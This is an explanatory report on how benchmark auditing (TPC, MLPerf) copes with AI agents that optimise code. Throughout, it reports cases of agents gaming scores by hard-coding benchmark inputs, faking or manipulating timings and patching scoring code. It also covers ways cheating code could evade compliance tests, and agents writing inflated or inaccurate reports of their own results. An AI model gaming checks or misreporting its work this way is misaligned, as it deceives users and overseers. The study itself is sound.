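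An auditor paid by the tested company has a reason to be lenient. The challenge period partly offsets this, because rivals have a strong incentive to look for violations. Their scrutiny is needed because audits are limited. The TPC acknowledges that an audit "does not guarantee compliance" and tells auditors to concentrate on a company's methods, not on verifying everything it discloses.

After the 60-day challenge period, the TPC can revoke an accepted result only for fraud, serious violations, or problems with pricing or availability. By then it is usually too late for a rival to challenge a lesser technical breach. SPEC, by contrast, attached its warning to one of Intel's results a year after publishing the result.

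For some benchmarks the TPC supplies a ready-made test program, which leaves less for an auditor to check. A board of at least three experts can approve these results in place of an auditor, normally within ten working days.

Shanley calls the auditors very effective but doesn't say how many results they rejected. Results that satisfied the rules could still exaggerate progress. The best TPC-A score rose from 33 transactions per second to 3,692, a 111-fold increase that Shanley thinks is too large to reflect only real-world gains. Early entrants had barely tuned their systems, and vendors later learned from one another how to run the test. Vendors also fixed performance bugs the benchmark had exposed, which would have helped customers.

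Auditors can't check a result that a company never submits. In January 2021 the TPC accused NVIDIA of altering a data-analysis benchmark and publicising the results without submitting them officially, according to BigDATAwire's *TPC Accuses Nvidia of Violating Rules in Benchmark Test* (2021). NVIDIA had reported running one version of the test 37 times as fast as the previous record holder. It denied wrongdoing and said it was working with the TPC to submit official results. Companies can also misuse the TPC's name or results in advertising. The TPC's *Press Releases* include a September 2009 reprimand to Oracle for violating its fair-use rules.

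### MLPerf's peer review

MLPerf measures how fast computers train AI models and how fast they run them (inference). In the stricter "closed" division for inference, companies have to use the models and data that MLCommons supplies. They may reduce the precision of a model's numbers, but they can't cache answers, remove parts of the model or adapt it to the benchmark, according to Embedded Computing Design's *MLPerf*. An "open" division allows more experimentation.

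Each MLPerf submission includes code, settings and logs. MLCommons's 2024 submission rules set a schedule of nearly four weeks from submission to publication. Competitors have a week to read the code and file objections, each citing the lines at fault and the rule they break. The review committee decides on the objections over the next week, and submitters then have a few days to correct their code or withdraw.

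Every submitter must review at least one other submission, and MLCommons pairs companies with similar numbers of results. If discussion doesn't settle an objection, the submitters vote, with one vote per organisation. A company may vote on an objection to its own submission. MLCommons accepts this because that company's competitors vote too, so the system relies on a balance of interests instead of neutral judges.

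The committee can overlook a fault that changes performance by less than 2 per cent and doesn't affect the competitors' ranking. After publication, it acts on a fault only if correcting it would lower performance by more than 5 per cent. Outsiders can't tell how many false results the review catches, because the committee keeps its deliberations and votes confidential.

A round can produce thousands of results, but reviewers don't have to start again for each one, because a company typically runs the same software on several machines and models. insideHPC's *MLCommons* (2022) reports nearly 5,300 performance results in one round. For a round in September 2025, MLCommons (2025) counted 1,472 results from a record 27 organisations, or about 55 each.

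### Tests for caching, accuracy and known seeds

MLPerf's load generator sends queries to the tested system and records how long the answers take. Companies run it in two modes. A performance run measures speed and normally doesn't save the answers, while an accuracy run saves and scores them all. A system could therefore do careless work in the performance run and still score well in the accuracy run. Wafer's reruns had a similar gap because they compared only the times.

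A compliance test called TEST01 addresses this by saving a random sample of answers during a performance run and comparing them with the answers from the accuracy run. Rounding can make an honest system's answers differ slightly, so a company whose system fails the comparison can submit accuracy scores for both sets of answers instead.

TEST04 checks for cached answers. The load generator sends the same input repeatedly, and the company compares the speed with a run on varied inputs. A system that does the full calculation each time should be about equally fast in both runs, while one that stores its answers will be much faster on the repeated input. But a system that stored answers for the whole dataset in advance would also be equally fast in both, so it would pass. Twinkle's eigensolver, which recognised matrices by their contents, could have passed this way if it had already seen them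 all.

TEST05 repeats the performance run with different random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the load generator's random choices, such as which inputs it sends and when. MLCommons gives companies the official seeds a week before the deadline, so they could tune a system to the exact sequence of queries it will receive. A system tuned this way would slow down when TEST05 changed the seeds.

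The 2024 rules required all three tests for ResNet-50, an image classifier, and TEST01 and TEST05 for several other models. MLCommons's list from early 2025 no longer includes TEST05. Companies still know the seeds for a week. Engineers working by hand could try only a limited number of changes in that time, but an agent can try hundreds.

MLPerf measures the speed of large language models in tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, so a system could raise its score by producing meaningless tokens after an answer has ended. A separate test for these models, TEST06, checks for this and checks that their output is consistent.

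Companies run all these tests themselves and have to explain any failure to the review committee. The test programs are public, so code that cheats could detect a compliance run and stop cheating until the run ended. Some of the agents' patches in SWE-fficiency already checked whether the benchmark was calling them.

### What an MLPerf auditor checks

MLPerf's inference rules have allowed at most two audits per round, one of a randomly drawn submission and possibly one of a submission chosen by the review committee. If all 27 organisations in the September 2025 round had been eligible for the random draw, each would have had a 1 in 27 chance of selection. At two rounds a year, a company would be drawn about once every 13 years. A company whose results look surprising is more likely to be audited, because the committee can choose its submission.

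According to Jiang's *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines*, an audit takes between four hours and several days. The auditor signs a non-disclosure agreement, connects to the company's machine, and confirms that the hardware and software match the submission. The auditor then chooses which benchmarks to rerun, and the new results should be within about 2 per cent of the originals.

The auditor can check for cached answers by asking the company to damage the model slightly, for example by removing a layer of ReLU functions. The damaged model should run at about the same speed but give bad answers. If the answers are still good, the system can't be calculating them from the model. This check would expose the stored dataset that TEST04 misses.

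The company must also show that its optimisations aren't specific to the benchmark. It might run the language model BERT with a different vocabulary size, or show that the software optimises other models in the same way. These checks are similar to a held-out test. Jiang also accepts developers' blog posts as possible evidence, but they are much weaker. The auditor decides whether the evidence is sufficient.

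The competing companies supply much of the expertise for policing the competition. Jiang, for example, also co-wrote the NVIDIA (2026) post announcing that the company's newest system led an MLPerf round that November.

### Rolling submissions in 2026

MLPerf traditionally published inference results twice a year. MLCommons (2026) decided this was too slow for a market in which new AI models appear every few weeks. It announced that companies could submit results for a new benchmark, MLPerf Endpoints, at any time from the second quarter of 2026. One purpose of the change is to let vendors include results in product launches. Peer review and audits remain compulsory. The announcement doesn't mention code written by AI, but more frequent updates suit software that agents can change every day.

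Software already accounts for much of the improvement in benchmark results. Rißka's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* reports enormous potential for better software on existing AMD, Intel and NVIDIA hardware, based on the September 2026 round. Reviewers have to work out why the same chip now gets a better result, which usually means reading code.

Endpoints also has the load generator send its queries to the system over a network, whereas in the older benchmark the two ran as a single process on the same machine. MLCommons made this change to simplify testing and to include cloud services. It should also make some harness exploits harder, such as replacing the timing functions, because the timer runs on another machine, but the server could still return cached answers.

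An automatic checker from MLCommons confirms that an Endpoints submission has the required files, long enough runs, consistent figures and accuracy that meets the target. These checks save reviewers time, but they don't cover how the system achieved its speed.

Some published figures also fall outside the review. CoreWeave (2026), a cloud company, advertised 6,496 tokens per second per GPU from an Endpoints round in July. In a footnote, it labelled this figure unverified because it had divided the system's total speed by its 68 GPUs, and MLCommons hadn't verified the per-GPU number.

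### When anyone can submit an optimised program

Companies spent hundreds of thousands of dollars, and sometimes millions, running TPC benchmarks in the 1990s, according to Shanley. This kept the number of results low, and TPC-A attracted only about 300 in total. GPU MODE's contests received nearly 183,000 submissions in 32 days. An MLPerf audit takes at least four hours, and at four hours per submission, one person working full-time would need more than 350 years to check them all.

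Contest organisers could audit only the likely prize winners, just as TPC auditors see only the results that a company wants to publish. But even a single audit can cost more than producing the software. Sakana's agents produced kernels for about $15 each, far less than four hours of an expert's time would cost. An audit on this scale makes sense only if many people will use the code or a lot of money depends on the result.

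The TPC and MLCommons also deal with companies that have reputations to protect. For some violations the TPC charges only $500 to $2,000, which is trivial next to the cost of a test, so companies probably worry more about losing a result or getting bad publicity. An anonymous developer who publishes a false speedup can abandon the account and open another. MLCommons keeps such people out of its official results by accepting submissions only from its members and their test partners. Its *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require anyone else to label their results as unverified. These rules leave most agent-written software unaudited.

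Competitors are also less likely to look for faults in such software. NVIDIA's rivals have good reason to read its code because they can lose sales to an inflated MLPerf result, but nobody except Luu had much reason to read FRE's code.

He may also have struggled to answer an auditor's questions. Jiang's guidelines require a company to explain how its system processes data and how it optimised the model. Someone who has left an agent to work alone for a month may not know, and the agent's explanation may be as unreliable as its claims about FRE's speed.

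The TPC's 60-day challenge period is about twice as long as Luu's agent spent writing and tuning FRE before it claimed to have beaten the Rust library. By the end of such a review, the agent could have replaced the tested version many times. This is less of a problem for software released in numbered versions and used for years, since an auditor can check one release. But the verdict wouldn't apply to the next release, and auditing every release would soon become expensive.

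Academic publishing offers an example of submissions outgrowing the supply of reviewers. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) describes a crisis at the service, which reviews computational linguistics papers. The service received about 17,000 submissions in May 2026, 38 per cent of them from authors with no available publication record. From October, each submission must come with a qualified reviewer or enter a lottery for any spare capacity. MLPerf also requires every submitter to review someone else's work, but this adds useful capacity only if the new submitters can judge the code.

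## What the cases share: why repeated selection on a score finds shortcuts

The number of attempts that agents make does more than overload auditors. It also affects which attempt wins. An agent loop keeps whichever version scores best, and the more versions it tries, the more likely the winner is to owe its score to luck or a shortcut. A simple model shows why:

measured gain = real gain + shortcut gain + noise

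The real gain is the improvement that users would get in their own work. The shortcut gain is any further rise in the score that wouldn't reach them, whether it comes from a harness exploit or from overfitting. Noise is random error in the timing. The loop has only the total to go on. (Large speedups multiply instead of adding, but taking logarithms turns the product into a sum.)

This table uses invented numbers to show how the two unwanted terms grow. In this example, no attempt makes the software any faster, timings have a random error of 2 per cent (one standard deviation), and each attempt has a 0.5 per cent chance of containing an exploit that the checks miss.

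| Attempts | Apparent gain of the best attempt, from noise alone | Chance of at least one undetected exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1% | 5% |
| 100 | 5.0% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 6.5% | 99% |

For n attempts, the middle column is 2 per cent multiplied by κ (1.54, 2.51 and 3.24), the average maximum of n draws from a standard bell curve. The last column is 1 − 0.995ⁿ.

### Noise

Real loops mix edits that help with edits that don't. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, adapt a standard statistical result to this situation. If the attempts' real effects vary around zero with standard deviation s, and the measurements have independent errors with standard deviation e, the best-looking attempt has on average

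measured gain = κ × √(s² + e²)

real gain = measured gain × s² / (s² + e²)

In another invented case, the agent makes 100 attempts, with s = 1 per cent and e = 2 per cent. The winning attempt appears 5.6 per cent faster but is really only 1.1 per cent faster. If better timing cuts e to 0.5 per cent, the measured gain halves to 2.8 per cent and the real gain doubles to 2.2 per cent.

Noise can also let harmful edits through. Suppose an edit makes the code 2 per cent slower and the comparison with the old version has a random error of 2 per cent. The edit will pass as an improvement about one time in six, and when it does, the code will appear about 1 per cent faster on average. A series of such edits could steadily slow the software while the log showed only gains.

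A loop that stores its best time and never measures it again can also reject real improvements. If luck made the current best look 5 per cent faster than it is, the loop will usually reject a later edit with a real gain of 3 per cent. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in.

Hu and Tang tested their model on loops in which language models rewrote their own instructions for answering questions. The noise came from the small set of test questions rather than from a timer. With 16 questions, the measured gains from the first accepted rewrites were too high by 9.1 percentage points on average. The model predicted 9.0, although it was several points out in some individual settings. For later rewrites, it predicted an overstatement of 9.7 points, but the actual overstatement was 5.2. Lock-in could explain the difference, but Hu and Tang didn't isolate the cause.

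### Shortcuts and the hardware limit

Noise can explain a speedup of a few per cent, but not Wafer's 104x. False speedups of that size come from exploits, and if each attempt has the same chance of finding one, a loop that makes enough attempts will almost certainly succeed. More attempts can also offset the benefit of better checks. If a stricter harness cut the hypothetical chance per attempt from 0.5 per cent to 0.05 per cent, a loop with 1,000 attempts would still have a 39 per cent chance of finding an exploit, the same as a loop with 100 attempts and the weaker harness.

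A loop tends to keep an exploit once it finds one, because hardware limits real speedups but not false ones. Suppose a program takes 1 ms and the chip needs at least 0.4 ms for the work. A legitimate version can achieve a speedup of at most 2.5x, but one that fakes a time of 0.01 ms scores 100x, so every legitimate version that follows will score lower.

The limit applies to running time, so real speedups can still be very large when the baseline is slow enough. Luo and colleagues' kernel for choosing relevant words ran 816 to 5,366 times as fast as PyTorch on 42 medium-length test cases by correctly skipping work that PyTorch did.

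Overfitting usually produces smaller, more believable gains, but the loop keeps those too. Removing a special case for the benchmark's inputs lowers the score, so the loop rejects the repair as a slowdown.

Agents also tend to build on the best version they have. In *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) gave language models ten random points on a mathematical function and their values, then asked for the next guess. The guess was always closest to the best point so far, even when the prompt asked for a method that explores more widely. Searching for programs differs from searching for points, but Zhao and colleagues describe a similar pattern in code optimisation, where later steps often extended an exploit from an earlier step.

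### Selection without intent

Repeated selection on a score can find shortcuts even when the agent doesn't want to deceive anyone. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) tested this with a loop that kept a new GPU kernel only if it beat the current best. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 worked on 22 scientific and cryptographic tasks for Apple chips, usually for 10 to 15 rounds. The loop scored each kernel on a few configurations, such as particular input sizes, and Gallego tested the final kernel on another that the loop had never used.

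The visible score rose by at least 5 per cent in 53 searches, but in 16 of them (30 per cent) the gain didn't carry over to the new configuration. Nine of the 16 kernels favoured the measured configurations, three used a method that happened to suit the measured data or sizes, and two gave wrong answers on the new configuration. The other two were real improvements, but they could add little speed on the new configuration because the original code already ran close to the hardware limit there.

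In one cryptographic task, a parameter called d was 2 in every visible test. Opus 4.7 added a fast path for d = 2 and reached a speedup of 8.14x, but with d = 3 the kernel was 10 per cent slower than the original code. The instructions prohibited hard-coding such values. The kernel technically met this rule because it read d as it ran and then checked whether it was 2.

Another of Opus 4.7's kernels contained no special case. Its new multiplication routine ran 2.1 times as fast as the old one in the measured mode, which used the routine three times per thread. A second mode used it 15 times per thread, which used up the chip's fastest storage and made the kernel about three times slower than the original. The second mode did not appear in the model's reasoning. The loop kept the kernel because the score did not cover that mode, much as Wafer's harness passed a kernel with a miscounted memory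 request.

Gallego concludes that selection pressure alone produces gaming, "without requiring intent". The multiplication routine is better evidence for this than the fast path, because the model called d = 2 "the benchmark case" when it wrote the fast path. The results come from one search per model and task on a single chip. When Gallego repeated three of the searches, the one for the d = 2 task again produced a kernel that was slower when d was 3, with a different special case, but the multiplication speedup didn't recur.

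Gallego also proved a limit on how far selection can inflate a score. Suppose that a search lasts T rounds, the agent learns only whether each version beat the best so far, and the harness averages over N randomly chosen configurations. With 95 per cent confidence, the winner's true average score is no more than r below its measured one, where B is the range of possible scores and

r = B × √(((T + 1) × ln 2 + ln 20) / 2N)

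With ten rounds and three configurations, r is 1.33B, which is more than the full range, so the measured score provides no guarantee. Reducing r to a tenth of the range would take about 530 configurations. The formula holds even for an agent that tries to deceive, so the inflation in an ordinary search may be much smaller.

Some agents take shortcuts knowingly. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and its two judges agreed that agents had hacked in 681 runs. In 404 of those runs (59.3 per cent), the agent either named the shortcut or questioned whether its method was valid. In 291, it named the shortcut and presented it as a success. A language model produced these counts by reading what the agents wrote, so the counts exclude any agent that recognised a shortcut without mentioning it.

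*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes models that acknowledged a game's rules in their reasoning and then broke them. Models that hacked once almost always hacked again in the same run, which the paper presents as further evidence of intent. The repetition is weaker evidence than the reasoning, because an agent would also repeat an honest mistake that raised its score.

The right remedy depends partly on the agent's intent. A warning can deter an agent that recognises a shortcut, but it would probably not have helped with the multiplication routine, because the model gave no sign of having noticed the problem.

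### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once policymakers use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this can happen, and performance benchmarks provide examples of all four.

**Regressional** Goodhart corresponds to the noise term in the model. Selecting for a high score also selects for lucky errors, which Manheim and Garrabrant consider unavoidable with any inexact measure. The winner is still likely to be better than average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional Goodhart the easiest form to beat, because statistics can correct for it, as Hu and Tang's formula does.

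**Extremal** Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the score into a range where its usual relationship with the goal no longer holds. Between 1.1x and 1.5x, a higher speedup usually means a faster kernel, but beyond the hardware limit it usually means a measurement fault. Overfitting is another example, because a benchmark's inputs may represent users' inputs well for ordinary code but badly for code that an agent has spent a month tuning to them.

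**Causal** Goodhart includes what Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, in which someone changes the measure without affecting the goal. Their example is a teacher who alters pupils' grades. Code that replaces a timing function likewise changes the recorded time without making the program faster.

**Adversarial** Goodhart involves a second party with goals of its own, such as Sun's compiler writers or contestants competing for a prize. AI agents are harder to classify. Manheim and Garrabrant treat the teacher's grades as a causal case only if the teacher is also the person pursuing the goal. By the same reasoning, o3's disabling of the clock is causal if o3 is merely the user's tool, and adversarial if o3 counts as a separate party. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) left out adversarial effects because its models were "not powerful enough" for such strategies.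 It said later models plausibly would be, and METR's report on o3 appeared less than three years later.

The harm from selection depends on how large the errors can get. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a measure that equals the goal plus a discrepancy. If the discrepancy follows a bell curve, Goodhart's law is very weak. If extreme discrepancies are much more common than extreme values of the goal (formally, if the discrepancy has a thicker power-law tail than the goal), the highest scores go with lower values of the goal. Faked timings may not follow a power law, but they resemble the second case because the hardware limits real gains but not false ones.

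### When a proxy can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when improving a proxy could never make the true outcome worse. They worked with reinforcement learning, in which a policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, and a reward function gives each action in each state a number. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the total reward that policy π can expect under two reward functions. The two functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

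J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If J₁ is the proxy and J₂ the true reward, moving from policy π to π′ improves the score but makes the outcome worse. If the set contains no such pair of policies, the functions are unhackable.

Their main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that it includes some policy and every small change to that policy's action probabilities. The set of all stationary policies, whose choices depend only on the current state, is one example. If two reward functions are unhackable on such a set, and neither gives every policy the same value, then they rank all the policies in the set in the same order. The proof assumes finite numbers of states and actions.

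An invented example illustrates the argument for policies that may choose at random, at the start, which other policy to follow. Suppose the true reward and the proxy agree on the best and worst policies, but a third policy lies 30 per cent of the way from worst to best by true reward and 60 per cent by the proxy. A policy that follows the best one with probability 45 per cent and the worst one otherwise lies 45 per cent of the way up on both scales. It beats the third policy on true reward but loses to it on the proxy, so the pair of reward functions is hackable. The argument fails only if the proxy puts every policy at the same point between worst and best as the true reward does.

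The main theorem doesn't cover finite sets of policies. If a finite set contains at least two policies that differ in how often they take each action in each state, then for every reward function there is a second, non-trivial one such that the pair is unhackable but not equivalent. An agent that has to submit one program of limited length chooses from a finite set, so the theorem doesn't prove that every benchmark can be gamed. Zhao and colleagues' summary, that Skalse and colleagues "proved almost no proxy is unhackable", leaves out the exception for finite sets.

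The result for finite sets guarantees that some safe proxy exists, but a particular benchmark may not be one. Two programs that a benchmark ranks in the wrong order are enough to show that it is hackable by this definition. SpecBench's visible tests are hackable because they ranked a lookup table above a genuine C compiler.

Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking, and they call their definition "arguably too strict". The definition doesn't account for how likely a search is to find the bad program. The selection model roughly accounts for this by including the chance of an exploit per attempt.

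*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a different test for reward hacking. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some ordinary base policy, and hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than Skalse and colleagues'. In software, the definition would not count a false speedup as hacking if it left users no worse off than before.

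### Why the hack rates can't be ranked

The table groups rates from the earlier cases by denominator. The GSO figure is the highest rate for any one model, not the overall rate, and comes from the post by Shetty and Jain (2025) that introduced GSO's hack detector.

| Source | Rate | Share of | What counted as a hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU MODE contests | 3.45%, later 0.37% | Submissions | Hacks the organisers knew about |
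| Lin and colleagues | 14.5% | Submissions | Anything the checks rejected, including low precision |
| Shetty and Jain | Up to 30% | Attempts by one model | Passed the tests, but a language model judged it a hack (including overfitting) |
| METR, general tasks | 0.7% | Runs | Exploiting scoring bugs or subverting the set-up |
| *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, KernelBench | 73.8% | Runs of 100 steps | Faster alone, but no faster training |
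| The same study, ALE-Bench | 46.8% | Runs of 100 steps | Better public score, but no better private score |
| Gallego | 30% | Winning kernels | Gain didn't carry over to a new configuration |
| KernelBench-Verified | 0.9% | Fast kernels that passed extra tests | Cheating that the researchers confirmed |

The third column alone can account for most of the differences. Suppose the hypothetical agent with a 0.5 per cent chance of an exploit per attempt does many runs of 100 attempts each. It would produce an exploit in 0.5 per cent of attempts, but 39 per cent of runs would contain at least one. If every exploit beats every honest version, 39 per cent of the final programs would also be exploits. If the researchers then discard every program that fails a stricter test, that share could fall close to zero.

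Definitions matter as much, and the same kernels give three different rates depending on which is used. Gallego's 30 per cent includes the two real improvements that had no room to show. It leaves out four kernels that passed the final test because the task descriptions had revealed its configuration and the models had written code for it. Removing the two and adding the four gives 18 of 53, or 34 per cent. Under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, with the original code as the base, only kernels that were slower than that code or gave wrong answers would count. Twelve of the 16 failures meet that definition, which gives 23 per cent.

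The choice of tasks can affect the hack rate more than anything else. According to Kouremetis, METR's hack rate was 0.7 per cent on general tasks and over 30 per cent on the AI research tasks in RE-Bench. Instructions also affect the rate. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) told agents to get the highest possible speedup on KernelBench "through ANY means you can find". A hack rate from such an experiment measures how many exploitable flaws the harness has, and is weak evidence of how agents behave in ordinary use.

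Comparisons within one study are safer, because the tasks, definitions and checks usually stay the same.

### Where the model fails

The model unrealistically gives every attempt the same independent chance of an exploit. An average of 0.5 per cent could mean that an agent cheats on every attempt at one task in 200 and never on the others. In that case, 1,000 attempts at a randomly chosen task would still have a 0.5 per cent chance of producing an exploit, not 99 per cent. Real agents fall in between, since they cheat more when they are stuck and copy cheats they have seen.

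More selection does not always mean more hacking, though the model can suggest that it does. In Weco's AIDE², the research agent hacked less often on kernels after successive rewrites. The difference is that AIDE² judged each rewrite on private data, so a trick that raised only the public score did not improve a rewrite's chance of being selected. Selection would therefore have favoured agents that relied less on such tricks.

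That explanation is incomplete, because the tasks used for selection didn't include kernels. The final agent had a rule for avoiding lucky one-off scores, but Srikanth and colleagues replayed its runs on the outside benchmarks and found that the rule had never changed which solution the agent chose. A change in search strategy may have mattered more. The original agent kept improving its highest-scoring solution, so in one run nearly everything it wrote descended from a single draft. The final agent switched between five strategies, which could have made it easier to abandon a draft that contained a shortcut.

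Private scores can also be faulty. In one of AIDE²'s tasks, the private scoring script crashed on every test case if a single one failed, and the final agent added a patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues describe the patch as a repair, but it probably also raised the agent's grade, and it would have counted as a hack under a strict rule against changing the scoring code.

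## How agent-made results differ from hand-tuned cheating, and what a suite score still shows

Engineers who tune software by hand also keep whatever raises the score, so the selection problem is older than AI agents. But agents have changed who can produce a false score and how easily, which affects how strong a good score is as evidence.

### Hand-made and agent-made shortcuts

Gaming a broad suite used to take rare skills. Luu got FRE's result with "a few minutes of typing", but he thinks that anyone faking the same result by hand would have needed to understand string-matching algorithms, regex engines and the processor instructions that handle many bytes at once, as well as something about compilers.

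Agents also replace expertise in legitimate optimisation work. The programmer sankalp, who had never worked professionally on GPU code, entered a GPU MODE contest to speed up QR decomposition, a way of splitting a matrix into two simpler ones. With OpenAI's Codex running in a loop, sankalp came 12th of 183, one place behind a principal engineer at NVIDIA. *Auto-research with codex* (2026), sankalp's account of the contest, describes more than 1,500 submissions in 14 days. That is more than a hundred a day, which an engineer writing each version by hand could hardly have managed. The AI subscriptions cost $220, or about 15 cents per submission, not counting GPUs or sankalp's own time.

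Sun's and Intel's compiler tricks each sped up one program in a suite, such as 179.art, and the geometric mean limited the effect on the overall score. An agent can work through every benchmark, or find one flaw in the harness that affects them all. Twinkle's stored answers worked on all 13 workloads in the eigendecomposition contest and cut the geometric mean from 29.9 ms to 1.2 ms, a factor of about 25. To get the same result from a single workload, Twinkle would have had to speed it up by a factor of 25¹³, more than a billion billion. One of its legitimate improvements cut one workload's time from about 120 ms to 113 ms, which changed the mean by less than 1 per cent.

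The person who publishes an agent's result may not know how the agent got it, whereas Sun's engineers knew what they had done to 179.art. Twinkle's owner had to ask how his entry had reached first place, even though the file's name contained the word "reuse". An honest person can therefore publish a false result, and questioning them won't necessarily reveal the mistake.

Agent-made code can also be hard to read. By the end of the contest, sankalp's project contained 560 named versions of the submission, and the later designs hard-coded details of particular matrix sizes. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, studied 1,262 performance fixes that agents had proposed to open-source projects. Of these, 46 per cent revised a group of related files together, compared with 27 per cent in an earlier study of human fixes, though the two studies covered different projects. A reviewer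 has to follow such a change through several files.

But hand-made tricks weren't necessarily easier to inspect. Sun and Intel didn't publish their compilers' source code, and outsiders still don't know what Intel's optimisation did. Anyone can read agent-written code if its owner publishes it, and some agents also keep a log of everything they tried.

### A high score as evidence of skill

People have always been able to fake a microbenchmark. A broad suite was harder to fake because it required finding tricks for many different programs. Anyone who could do that could probably have made software faster legitimately, so a high score was evidence of skill even to readers who couldn't inspect the code. Economists call this kind of evidence a costly signal, meaning that it is informative because few people are able to fake it.

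An invented example shows what happens when faking becomes cheap. Suppose that 1,000 projects try to reach the top of a suite.

| Situation | Projects with a real gain | Projects with a false gain | Share of high scores that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming takes months of expert work | 20 | 2 | 91% |
| Agents make false gains cheap | 20 | 98 | 17% |
| Agents make real gains cheaper too | 200 | 80 | 71% |

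In the second row, agents find a shortcut in a tenth of the 980 projects without a real gain, and the owners don't notice. About five out of six high scores are false, even though nobody has lied.

Readers who can't tell real gains from false ones may start to doubt them all. Luu used to examine most of the performance claims he came across. There are now too many, so he assumes a claim is misleading unless he has some reason to believe it. He makes an exception for a project called pgrust, whose optimisations he hasn't studied, because he trusts the programmer who started it. He accepts that he will sometimes dismiss good work. This approach most hurts unknown programmers, who could once have proved themselves with a suite score.

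### Real optimisation has become cheaper too

The third row of the table shows why easy gaming isn't enough to make a high score worthless. If agents also help ten times as many projects achieve real gains, most high scores again reflect real gains. The argument that high scores have become worthless therefore holds only if gaming has become easier relative to legitimate optimisation.

Legitimate optimisation has become easier. Codex helped sankalp write code that ran 232 times as fast as the contest's baseline, a standard library routine. The LessWrong post *an apple picking model for ai r and d* describes TTT-Discover, a system that wrote a kernel for the protein-structure program AlphaFold that was more than 15 per cent better than the best human version. The expert engineers who had set the task called the result "legit" and said it used a similar strategy to the best human entries but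 carried it out better.

*fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* (Fulcrum, 2026) compares real and false gains by the same agent. Fulcrum, which is developing a benchmark of AI research skills, asked three models to cut the time it takes to train an image classifier to 94 per cent accuracy on one GPU. The record was 1.98 seconds, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't beat it. Claude Fable 5 beat it by starting training on smaller versions of the images, a known technique that no published record for this task had used. Its best run took 1.83 seconds, a real improvement of 7.6 per cent.

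The same run would have scored 1.77 seconds if Fulcrum had let Fable 5 prepare the data before timing began, and 1.73 seconds if it had also let the agent pick out faster machines. The harness that timed the agents as they worked measured a gain of 22.0 per cent. Shortcuts may not explain all of that difference, because the harness timed each version only 4 to 16 times, whereas Fulcrum ran the final solution 200 times.

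Fable 5 often turned to shortcuts after running out of legitimate ideas. In one run it declared its work complete with half its budget left, and the loop prompted it to keep improving. The model then left the GPU idle for 60 seconds before each timed run. The cooler chip ran slightly faster, which saved about 9 milliseconds.

The effort needed for gaming, relative to real optimisation, therefore seems to depend on how fast the software already is. On the contest's most important matrix size, sankalp reached 5 ms within a day. Below an overall time of about 3 ms, progress became much harder and needed more human guidance. Real gains become harder to find as software approaches the hardware limit, but resting the GPU or storing an answer takes about as much effort as before. The argument based on effort is strongest at the top of a competitive leaderboard and weakest for slow software that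 nobody has tried to improve.

Checking has also become cheaper, which could remove some of the false gains. In *Below the Stopwatch*, Sehgal, Panahandeh and colleagues (2026) had an agent write test programs for performance changes without seeing what the changes were supposed to achieve. It produced a usable test for 91 of 150 changes, at about $0.37 per change. But the tests may not resemble real use, and they help only if someone runs them.

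### When the agent writes the benchmark and the report

An agent that writes software often also writes the benchmark and reports the results. If it misunderstands what it should measure, the code, benchmark and report can be consistent with each other and still be wrong. Luu warns that language models are "good at doing bad benchmarking", so a model's careless benchmark can't confirm even a real improvement. He has also asked models to assess other people's performance claims, and their answers had some relation to his own judgement but were often quite wrong.

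*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a related problem. The research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a method for training language models that would match a recent human method neither model had seen. After an adjustment for the extra time it took, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain. Fable 5's method didn't help at all.

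Both models' reports made the results look better than they were. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. Their transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5's report mentioned the repeats only in passing and for only some of the measurements, and GPT-5.6 Sol's left them out. Both reports also described the new methods in detail, though these methods had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them.

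Owen and Bye say that the reports weren't directly untrue, and they can't tell whether the models were cheating or confused. Their evidence is only two reports on one research task, which wasn't about software speed. But Fulcrum found similar errors in speed work. In one of its runs, Fable 5 wrote in its final report that it had cut the training time from about 12 seconds to 1.88. The starting program had taken about 2.17 seconds, and the figure of 12 appeared nowhere else in the transcript. Fable 5 also listed as its own several techniques that were already in the program Fulcrum had supplied.

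Coding agents also make unreliable claims in everyday programming. Sehgal and colleagues collected 1,343 proposed changes that agents said improved performance. For 57.3 per cent of them, the agent offered only reasoning or no evidence. Of the 82 changes the researchers measured, 32 made the code faster, 28 made no clear difference and 22 made it slower. One change to a program called iPhotron was meant to save work by using ready-made thumbnails, but the test took 11 times as long, apparently because the new code kept listing the contents of the thumbnail folder. In the test, that folder held 500 unrelated files, so ordinary users might see a smaller slowdown.

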